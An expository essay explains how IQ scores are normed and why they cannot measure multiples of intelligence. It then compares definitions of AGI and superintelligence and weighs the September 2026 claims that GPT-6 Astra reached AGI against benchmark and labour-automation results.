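# AGI, superintelligence and the limits of IQ comparisons

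## How IQ scores are made, and what AGI and ASI stand for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, though writers disagree about which human and which tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than humans in virtually all domains. Writers also disagree about whether it must outperform the best individual or whole large organisations. People commonly picture AGI as a human-level mind and ASI as something like a god. Those who want to put a number on the gap often use IQ, and give the superintelligence a score of 1,600, 10,000 or one million.

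In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) of Google DeepMind places AGI and ASI on a single continuum of general intelligence. But a continuum needs something that varies along it, and the essayist Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, doubts that anyone has found it. He complains that AI developers talk about intelligence as a quantity but have never justified the assumption that it is one.

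Talk of giant IQs conflates three questions: whether one mind is more capable than another, how much more capable it is, and whether people could tell. Whether a figure like 10,000 can answer the second question depends on how psychologists calculate a person's IQ.

### From right answers to a score

An intelligence test begins as a collection of questions, which psychologists call items. Alfred Binet, who devised the first such test in France in the early twentieth century, had children repeat sentences and strings of digits, define words such as "house" and "money", and explain how a fly, an ant, a butterfly and a flea are alike. The psychologist Elsbeth Stern writes in *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* (2017) that today's items still resemble Binet's.

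Developers then try the items out on people. *Binet's Error* explains that an item's difficulty is the proportion of test takers who get it right, and the item is useful only if that difficulty is systematic. Difficulty in this sense depends on the people tested, and an item that everybody passes or everybody fails doesn't help developers rank them. Reviewers also look for items that would trip people up for irrelevant reasons. In *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues*, Pearson, which publishes the widely used Wechsler tests, describes having colour-blind people and specialists in colour-blindness check its materials.

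The norm group is the sample of people whose results determine what each score means. For the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), released in August 2024, it was 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90 who took the test between February 2023 and January 2024. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024) report in *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* that the group had 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that, in proportions that closely match the US census for sex, ethnicity, education and region.

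With the norm group in hand, the publisher can turn points into ranks and ranks into IQs. Take a thirty-year-old who earns 50 points on an imaginary test. Fifty points mean nothing yet. The examiner looks up how other people of that age did and finds that 97.7% of them scored lower. On a bell curve, the spot with 97.7% of the area to its left lies two standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation is the usual unit of spread around an average). By convention the mean is 100 and the standard deviation 15, so the IQ is 100 + 2 × 15 = 130, a level that about 2.3% of people reach or exceed. In general:

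IQ = 100 + 15*z*

where *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below the mean that matches the person's rank. The 50 points have dropped out. They served to find the rank, and the rank alone fixes the IQ.

Real tests convert scores this way twice. Pearson's sample *WAIS-5 Score Report with Demographically Referenced Scores* (2026) shows the steps for a 70-year-old woman. Her 38 points on Vocabulary become a "scaled score" of 14, on a scale with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, which puts her at the 91st percentile for her age. Her 15 points on Block Design, a visual-spatial subtest, become a 6, at the 9th percentile. Her scaled scores on seven subtests add up to 64, which a table converts to a full-scale IQ of 94, at the 34th percentile. The report also gives a 95% confidence interval of 89 to 99, which is fairly narrow by the standards of psychology. When 201 people took the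 WAIS-5 twice, about a month apart, their two IQs correlated at .93.

The same specimen shows how much the score for the same answers depends on the comparison group. The woman's 17 points on Symbol Search, a test of speed, convert to a score of 7 when compared with people her own age and 4 when compared with people aged 20 to 34. Her overall rank falls from the 34th percentile to the 21st when she is compared with people who, like her, have about 16 years of education.

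Psychologists compare people with their own age group because abilities peak at different times of life. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) found that verbal comprehension in the WAIS-5 norm data peaked at ages 45 to 54, while reasoning with new material, visual-spatial skill and processing speed were highest at 20 to 24, the youngest group studied.

Norms also go out of date. For most of a century, Americans gained about three IQ points a decade on any fixed test, a rise known as the Flynn effect, so old norms inflate new test takers' scores. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman studied 186 people who took both the 2008 and 2024 editions of the adult test, in counterbalanced order, and estimated the recent gain at only 1.2 points a decade. A comparison of 98 sixteen-year-olds gave the same figure. Even at that slower pace, an IQ of 100 represents a slightly different performance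 in each edition, because the publisher resets the scale to keep the average at 100.

### The older quotient

The "Q" in IQ stands for quotient, and the first IQs really were quotients. William Stern, a German psychologist, divided a child's mental age, meaning the age group whose average score the child matched, by the child's actual age. Later users multiplied the result by 100:

IQ = (mental age ÷ actual age) × 100

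A six-year-old who does as well as the average eight-year-old has a ratio IQ of 133. William Stern, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, wanted a number that would stay put while the child grew up, a constant to set beside Binet's ever-rising mental age. (Stern later turned into a sharp critic of IQ testing, as the historical study *William Stern* recounts.)

The formula breaks down for adults. Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test for Americans, saw in 1916 that measured ability improves little after 15 or 16, while actual age keeps rising. In an example from *What Is Mental Age?*, by the test vendor Riot IQ, an average 40-year-old with a mental age of 16 would have an IQ of 16 ÷ 40 × 100 = 40. The formula was also unreliable for children, whose minds grow in spurts and plateaus, so a given ratio did not stand for the same level of ability at every age. *Use of the SB5 in the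 Assessment of High Abilities* (Ruf, 2003) gives that inconsistency as the main reason publishers dropped the formula. Robert Yerkes and other American psychologists had already begun to compare people with others of the same age when David Wechsler's 1939 test dropped the quotient. The replacement, often called the deviation IQ, is the rank-based score that the WAIS-5 uses.

Older ratio scores still circulate, though, and they make very high IQs seem more common than they are. One edition of the Stanford-Binet test, Form L-M, kept a modified ratio score, and specialists in gifted children used it until the early 1990s. They found far more children with very high scores than a bell curve would predict. Ruf supposes that an IQ "near 200" for Einstein is a ratio estimate. A five-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old, for example, has a ratio IQ of 200, whereas a deviation IQ of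 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would score that high.

### The general factor, and what IQ predicts

One number can summarise several subtests because scores on them correlate. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on verbal problems also tended to do well on numerical and spatial ones. The general factor, or *g*, is a statistical summary of this tendency. Calculating it requires data on the differences among many people, so it can't be extracted from one person's results. Pearson cites a closer relation to *g* as one reason for basing the WAIS-5 IQ on seven subtests when ten were available.

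Psychologists still disagree about how much weight to give the full-scale score. Some consider it the best measure the test produces, while others think it hides large differences between one person's abilities. The second group could point to Pearson's sample report, in which the woman has an IQ of 94 but a verbal score of 114 and a visual-spatial score of 79.

The practical case for IQ is that it predicts outcomes such as school grades and success at work. Researchers measure the strength of a prediction with a correlation, which is 0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect one and −1 for a perfect inverse one. *The Predictive Validity of Four Intelligence Tests for School Grades* reports a meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues that found a correlation with grades of about .44, or .54 after statistical corrections. *Does Students’ Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic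 Status and Academic Achievement?* gives a higher range, .61 to .77, for standardised school tests. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* argues that the correlation is partly self-fulfilling, because test designers since Binet have written their items with schoolwork in mind, making IQ tests and school tests in effect versions of one another. This objection is stronger for exams than for success at work, which does not resemble a test.

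At work, however, the relation is weaker, and its size is the main dispute in the field.

| Estimate for job performance | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter (1998), corrected | .51 |
| Sackett and colleagues (2022), corrected, twentieth-century data | .31 |
| Twenty-first-century data, corrected | .22 |
| Twenty-first-century data, as observed | .16 |

The last two rows come from *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a meta-analysis of 153 samples with 40,740 people. Much of the disagreement is about how to correct the correlation between test scores and job performance. Measures of job performance are unreliable, which lowers the observed correlation. Employers may also have already rejected low scorers, so researchers see only some of the applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction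 and adjust the correlation upwards to allow for it. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had adjusted too much, and suggested that structured interviews may predict performance better than ability tests do. SIOP, the American society for industrial and organizational psychologists, quotes Sackett in *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance* calling the work a "course correction" to the field. Defenders of the higher figures reply that the new estimates depend on subjective choices, especially the decisions not to correct for range restriction and to ignore job complexity.

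That argument is unsettled, but the observed .16 does not depend on it. Even if the correlation is .22, a worker with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, would on average perform less than half a standard deviation better than a typical colleague. So although IQ is related to job performance across workers in general, an employer can predict rather little about any one worker from it.

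### Order, differences and multiples

Whether IQ scores can show how much more intelligent one mind is than another depends on the kind of scale they belong to. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who came first and second but not how far apart they were. On an interval scale, differences have meaning too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples also have meaning, and four kilograms is twice as heavy as two.

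IQ scores start as ranks, which are ordinal. The test's publisher then converts the ranks to points using a bell curve, and that choice of curve produces the even spacing that makes IQ look like an interval scale. Nobody first established that the step in ability from 100 to 115 equals the step from 130 to 145. A different curve would have made one step larger and the other smaller without changing anyone's rank.

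IQ is even further from being a ratio scale, because an IQ of zero would not mean an absence of intelligence. It would lie 6.67 standard deviations below the mean and be as rare as an IQ of 200. So a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. The old quotient doesn't support such comparisons either, because it is a ratio of ages. Warne (2025), in *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a modern IQ as a person's standing within a human population, which cannot be multiplied.

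### Ceilings and the highest scores

Every test also has a ceiling, the level of ability above which it no longer separates test takers because they all answer nearly everything correctly. Two bright adults who both get full marks will have the same score, even if their abilities differ widely.

A test can offer very high scores and still have too few hard questions for the most able children. Ruf makes this point about Form L-M, which ran out of hard questions for some exceptionally gifted children of 10 or 11. The WISC-V, the Wechsler test for children, has a related problem, because its ordinary tables stop at a scaled score of 19 for every subtest. A child who has just turned six reaches 19 in Vocabulary with 31 points, and one who earns all 54 gets the same score. *Extended Norms*, which Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) wrote for Pearson, has tables that go up to 28 and give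 the two children different scores. By eleven and a half, though, full marks in Vocabulary earn only a 23, because the test has no more questions that could earn a higher score.

The adult score charts in Pearson's WAIS-5 report stop at 160. According to Ruf, modern IQ scores usually top out between 150 and 160. On a bell curve, about one person in 31,600 scores 160 or higher, but the WAIS-5 norm group had only 2,020 people, so the top of the scale depends more on the curve than on a count of actual test takers.

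Some special tables go higher. The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, from 2003, has an "Extended IQ" with a theoretical upper limit of 225, and the extended WISC-V tables raise the limit for composite scores to 210. Hardly anyone scores that high. Of the 2,200 children in the WISC-V norm group, 16 had a composite score of 150 or more on any part of the test, and Raiford and colleagues expect a full-scale IQ of 180 in one child out of 20 million. They also tried the extended tables on 108 children whom specialists had identified as highly gifted, and the highest full-scale IQ among them was 162.

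## What "human-level" means in definitions of AGI

An IQ score compares a person with a norm group whose makeup anyone can look up, but "human-level AI" usually has no specified comparison group. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what help and effort each side may use. Definitions also differ on whether a machine can make up for failure in one area with excellent performance in another. People who answer these questions differently can disagree about whether AGI exists even when they look at the same test results.

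The term "AGI" was loosely defined from the start. Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. The AI researcher Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026).

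### Which people, and which tasks

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Since the standard is paid work, the humans are presumably the people who do that work for a living, and a system has to outperform them, not just match them. It can still fail at many jobs, because the definition covers only "most" work. METR's *AGI*, a short overview by an organisation that tests AI models, defines the term more strictly as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that take months.

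Definitions based on work also have to account for price. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a 2014 discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes a machine that does a task as well as a person at any cost from one that does it for a person's wage. The two would have very different effects on society. If replacing workers were enough, farm machinery might have reached human level long ago, because almost everyone used to work in farming. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered an even simpler criterion, defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

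Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, from 2023, rates AI on how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them. The second rating has five levels, from "Emerging" (comparable to an unskilled person) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person). The paper places the ChatGPT and Gemini of the time at "Emerging" because they covered many domains but fell below the median skilled adult in most of them. A system at that median would be "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

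*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with the "Competent" level. But it takes the median of today's humans in general rather than skilled ones. This makes a large difference for specialised tasks. The median person can't draft a contract or read an X-ray, so a machine could match that person at either task and still be useless to a law firm or a hospital. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, chose a third group: a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Shane Legg is an author of all three papers.

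François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so he doesn't think performance is the right thing to measure. In his view, a program that has practised chess over millions of games has shown skill but not necessarily intelligence. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, accordingly reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn anything a person can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI tests, a series of puzzles that ordinary people can solve without training but AI long could not.

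Even here, when ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the tasks, it is describing what a group of people can do collectively, and a typical individual would score lower. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the private tasks of the first ARC-AGI test. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. For the second test, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the designers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved.

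| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | Are gaps allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Not stated; in effect, people paid to do the work | Economically valuable work | Yes, since "most" is enough |
| *Levels of AGI* (2023), "Competent" | Median skilled adult | Non-physical tasks | Some |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Tests in ten areas of human cognition | Not at 100%, but the average hides them below that |
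| Genewein and colleagues | Median human | Cognitive tasks | Some, since "most" is enough |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education | Tests of ten cognitive faculties | Visible, because each faculty has its own score |
| ARC Prize | Members of the public | Learning new skills | No, since the definition covers "any skill" |

### Ten domains and one percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues offer the most detailed attempt to turn a definition of AGI into a number. They require an AGI to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its cognitive skills, and take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory to classify human abilities, using decades of data on which test scores rise and fall together. It puts the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below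 it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One version lists sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones and build ten domains from the rest, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains.

Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. (An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, and some later work still uses that figure.)

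| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
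| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of somebody met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot which shape is a rotated copy of another | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

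The framework is a list of tasks for people to try on an AI system and mark by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a fixed set of questions because automatic tests usually cover only part of the ability they are meant to measure, and because people can switch to better tests as these appear. They also recommend rephrasing questions to check whether the model still answers correctly, since companies sometimes train their models on material very close to a known test.

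A score of 100% is harder to reach than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not anyone with a college degree. Many graduates would lose points on the sample questions about calculus, musical rhythm or the role of Iran's Guardian Council. It is unclear how many points they would lose, because the percentages don't come from a human sample. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. They propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions and reporting, for each faculty, what share of the people the system outperforms, which would give AI something like a norm group.

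GPT-5's score of 57% measures how much of the human standard it has met, not how intelligent it is relative to a person. Each domain has a ceiling, like the subtests of an IQ test. For example, a system can earn at most 10 points for mathematics, however far it goes beyond what an educated adult can do. Because the total can't go above 100%, it can't show by how much one superhuman system exceeds another.

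GPT-5's most serious gap is in storing long-term memories, where it scores zero. Hendrycks and colleagues liken this to amnesia, since users have to give the system the context again in every interaction. Developers partly compensate by giving a model an enormous amount of text to read before it answers, and they compensate for invented facts by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues instead assess what a system accomplishes, not how, and they include its built-in tools. They acknowledge the drawback that, by the same logic, picking up a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

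There don't seem to be any scores for newer models. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the November 2026 paper on human-AI coevolution still used the original table. The 57% score is therefore for a model from 2025. Current models would very likely do better, but nobody has shown how much better on memory.

### What an average hides

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the domains at all. With a simple average, excellence in mathematics can offset a complete lack of memory, whereas people's abilities depend on one another and a severe failure in one tends to damage the rest. Fourati proposes a generalised mean, in which a number *p* controls how far strengths may offset weaknesses. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten domain scores on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

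M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores lower the result more. If a system is scored in only two domains and gets 1.0 in one and 0.1 in the other, its ordinary average is 0.55. Its geometric mean, at *p* = 0, is the square root of 1.0 × 0.1, or about 0.32. Its harmonic mean, at *p* = −1, is about 0.18.

GPT-5 had 58% in the version of the scores that Fourati used. The formula gives it 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0 and almost nothing at *p* = −0.5. Fourati then averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

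The zero for memory causes a technical problem, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and a negative *p* would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces any zero with a floor of 0.000001, and the result depends heavily on that choice. With a floor of 0.01, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% instead of 16%, and its combined score would rise from 24% to about 36%. The test results can't be used to determine which floor is right, because the marks are too coarse to distinguish an ability of 1% from one ten thousand times smaller.

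Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on the second ARC-AGI test, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But the ARC-AGI figure is the share of puzzles solved, while Fourati's is a mean of ten ratings, so there is little reason to expect them to agree, and a match for a couple of models is weak support for Fourati's measure.

The basic objection is still sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They note that a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory and be severely impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. The disagreement matters little for deciding when AGI has arrived, because a system needs full marks in every domain to reach 100% on either measure. The averaging method affects only how close a system appears to be before then, and GPT-5 could score 57%, 36% or 24% depending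 on the method.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI's chief scientist urged extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day as Huang's post, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

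Huang had made a similar claim in March, based on a very different test. Fortune (2026) reported that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved. In September Huang gave no test. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia processors on which Astra had trained. Huang's stake in the answer is a reason to want somebody else to set the standard, as Aguilera Briones argues about definitions in general, though it doesn't make the claim wrong.

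Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, agreed that Huang's statement looked like marketing but accused Marcus of switching to a harder standard. Marcus had helped write one definition of AGI but was now judging Astra by a list of ten tasks from a bet, several of which Forrester thought were closer to superintelligence.

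In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with proposed tests for AGI dating back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The society concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had tried Astra on some of the proposed ones. For the imitation game, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Astra's available results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating business processes. The society declined to credit Astra with OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, because a stronger internal model had found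 it.

#### ARC-AGI-3

Astra's strongest claim came from the third ARC-AGI test, which consists of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. Earlier in 2026, leading models scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with an alternative. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. On Astra's low-effort setting, switching to the alternative raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%. OpenAI had already complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard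 setup made an earlier model look much weaker than it was.

The people who played these games kept their memories between moves, so a model that keeps its reasoning is arguably more comparable to them. ARC Prize uses the standard setup because it treats models from all companies alike, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with its own notes. Whichever setup is fairer, a claim that Astra is "human-level" would have to specify both the test and the setup.

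ARC Prize also directly compared Astra's efficiency on unfamiliar tasks with that of about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among players who finished, which is somewhat demanding because it excludes those who gave up. With its reasoning retained and its effort at maximum, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average.

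Even so, ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life, whereas ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire. Counting actions also leaves out Astra's prior training. Joscha Bach, a researcher Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first. Someone who counts training as part of learning can therefore accept Astra's result on the games and still deny that it learns as efficiently as a person.

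#### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is more relevant to OpenAI's own definition. It is a collection of freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include architecture, animation, audio production, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators judge whether an AI agent's result is at least as good as the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

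The Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that the best rate on the index rose from 2.5% at its release in 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, reached by Anthropic's Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra in a table on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

On about four projects in five, Astra's work was not as good as the professional's. The standard in OpenAI's charter is AI that outperforms humans at most valuable work, and on this evidence Astra did not meet it when its maker's president said "we're there". Fable 5.2 doesn't meet it yet either, though it is much closer. The index is a limited sample that leans towards design and media, and it counts a nearly finished project as a failure. Still, it measures something close to what the charter describes, and it compares AI with the people who did the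 work.

#### Which definitions Astra meets

Astra easily counts as AGI under some definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. By that standard, AGI is several years old and did not begin with Astra. Forrester places Astra just inside the "Competent" range. Marcus would require more. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to an earlier claim that AGI had arrived, he and two colleagues argue that people confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility.

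Aguilera Briones had run a similar exercise, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based purely on performance but failed under Google DeepMind's levels, the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's skill-acquisition view. There wasn't enough evidence to judge it under economic definitions. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and the models have since improved a great deal. But better models won't settle the argument by themselves while people disagree about what a system must do to count as AGI.

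### A threshold and not a resemblance

Under the stricter definitions, the first AGI would have strengths and weaknesses unlike a human's, even though "human-level" also suggests that they would be roughly the same. If a machine must equal an educated adult in each of the ten domains, it qualifies only when its last ability reaches that standard. Because its abilities improve at different rates, the others will have had years to surpass the standard by then.

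For example, GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none in long-term memory. If a successor earns full marks for memory as well, its mathematics will have improved beyond the 2025 level. GPT-6 Astra can already solve nearly all the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, far beyond what a well-educated adult could manage, although most of its freelance work falls short of a professional's. *Superintelligence Reading Group* made the general point in 2014 that a machine at least as good as people at every skill might seem "very super-human" rather than "human-level".

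The argument assumes a jagged profile, meaning abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A machine whose abilities all rose together could reach human level on every task at about the same time, but no leading AI system has developed that way. On the Remote Labor Index, the time a project took a professional doesn't predict whether an AI will succeed at it. According to the Center for AI Safety, AI agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

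Under a looser definition that requires only the median human level on most tasks, AGI can arrive with some weaknesses, but it will also have superhuman strengths. Genewein and colleagues expect this of the first AGI, since current models are already superhuman in many respects but lack generality.

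## What superintelligence means

If the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, then being superhuman at some tasks, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic, can't be enough for ASI. The main definitions require much more, though they differ widely in how much.

The US government uses the term more broadly. An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. A spam filter meets this definition. Senator Bernie Sanders presumably meant something narrower when he called on Congress to ban superintelligence.

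### From the ultraintelligent machine to AI++

The idea dates from the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The activity that mattered most to Good was designing machines, because an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

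Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires a much less capable machine than his definition does. A machine that was better than every engineer at designing AI could start the explosion even if it was bad at writing novels and judging people. His definition therefore describes the machines an explosion would produce better than the one that would start it.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His term for superintelligence is "AI++", a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. With these grades, a sceptic can say which step seems doubtful: that people will build AI at all, that AI will lead to AI+, or that AI+ will lead to AI++. Good's reasoning about machines that design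 machines supports the last step. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

Recognising AI+ only requires ranking minds by intelligence. AI++ is harder to test for because it compares two gaps, one between a mouse and a genius and the other between the genius and the machine. That comparison requires at least an interval scale, on which differences have meaning. IQ can't provide one, if only because no norm group includes mice. Chalmers openly assumes, for the sake of argument, a measure that gives every system an intelligence value.

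In one of Chalmers's illustrations, each machine spends two years of its own thinking time creating a successor that is twice as fast and "10% more intelligent". Each generation takes half as long as the one before, so an unlimited number would fit into four years if physics allowed it. "Twice as fast" has a clear meaning, but "10% more intelligent" requires a ratio scale of intelligence, with a true zero, which nobody has.

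The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the definition that people now quote most often. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the best human brains at almost everything, from scientific creativity to social skills and wisdom. His 2014 book, as quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that matters. Because the later wording doesn't mention the "best" brains, a literal reading might include a machine that is far above the average person but below the leading specialists, although the earlier version suggests that Bostrom meant to set a higher bar.

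Bostrom and Chalmers define superintelligence by what a system can do. Bostrom's 1998 paper leaves open whether the system runs on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. Chalmers proposes judging intelligence by behaviour alone, because machines that produce superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

### Google DeepMind's bar

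Comparing an AI with the cleverest individual leaves out much of what people can do, because they design aircraft and develop vaccines in groups. In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026, revised November 2026), Genewein and colleagues therefore set the bar for ASI above large groups of experts. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform such a group on virtually every task that people care about, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Thirty thousand experts, for example, would put in 300,000 person-years over the decade, and the ASI would have to do better within a year. If a lone genius would do better than the group at a task, the ASI would have to beat the genius.

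The imagined experts are limited to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. If they could always use the latest technology, including AI, every advance in AI would raise the human score. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by inventing an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues point out that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to do that. Deep learning also took off just after 2010, so the experts would have hardly any useful AI.

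Nobody can run this comparison, though, because it would require recruiting thirty thousand experts and taking away everything invented since 2010. Researchers can still test whether machines solve problems that whole fields failed to solve for years. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that machines can already get ahead of human experts on particular questions in mathematics, but an ASI would have to do so in almost every field.

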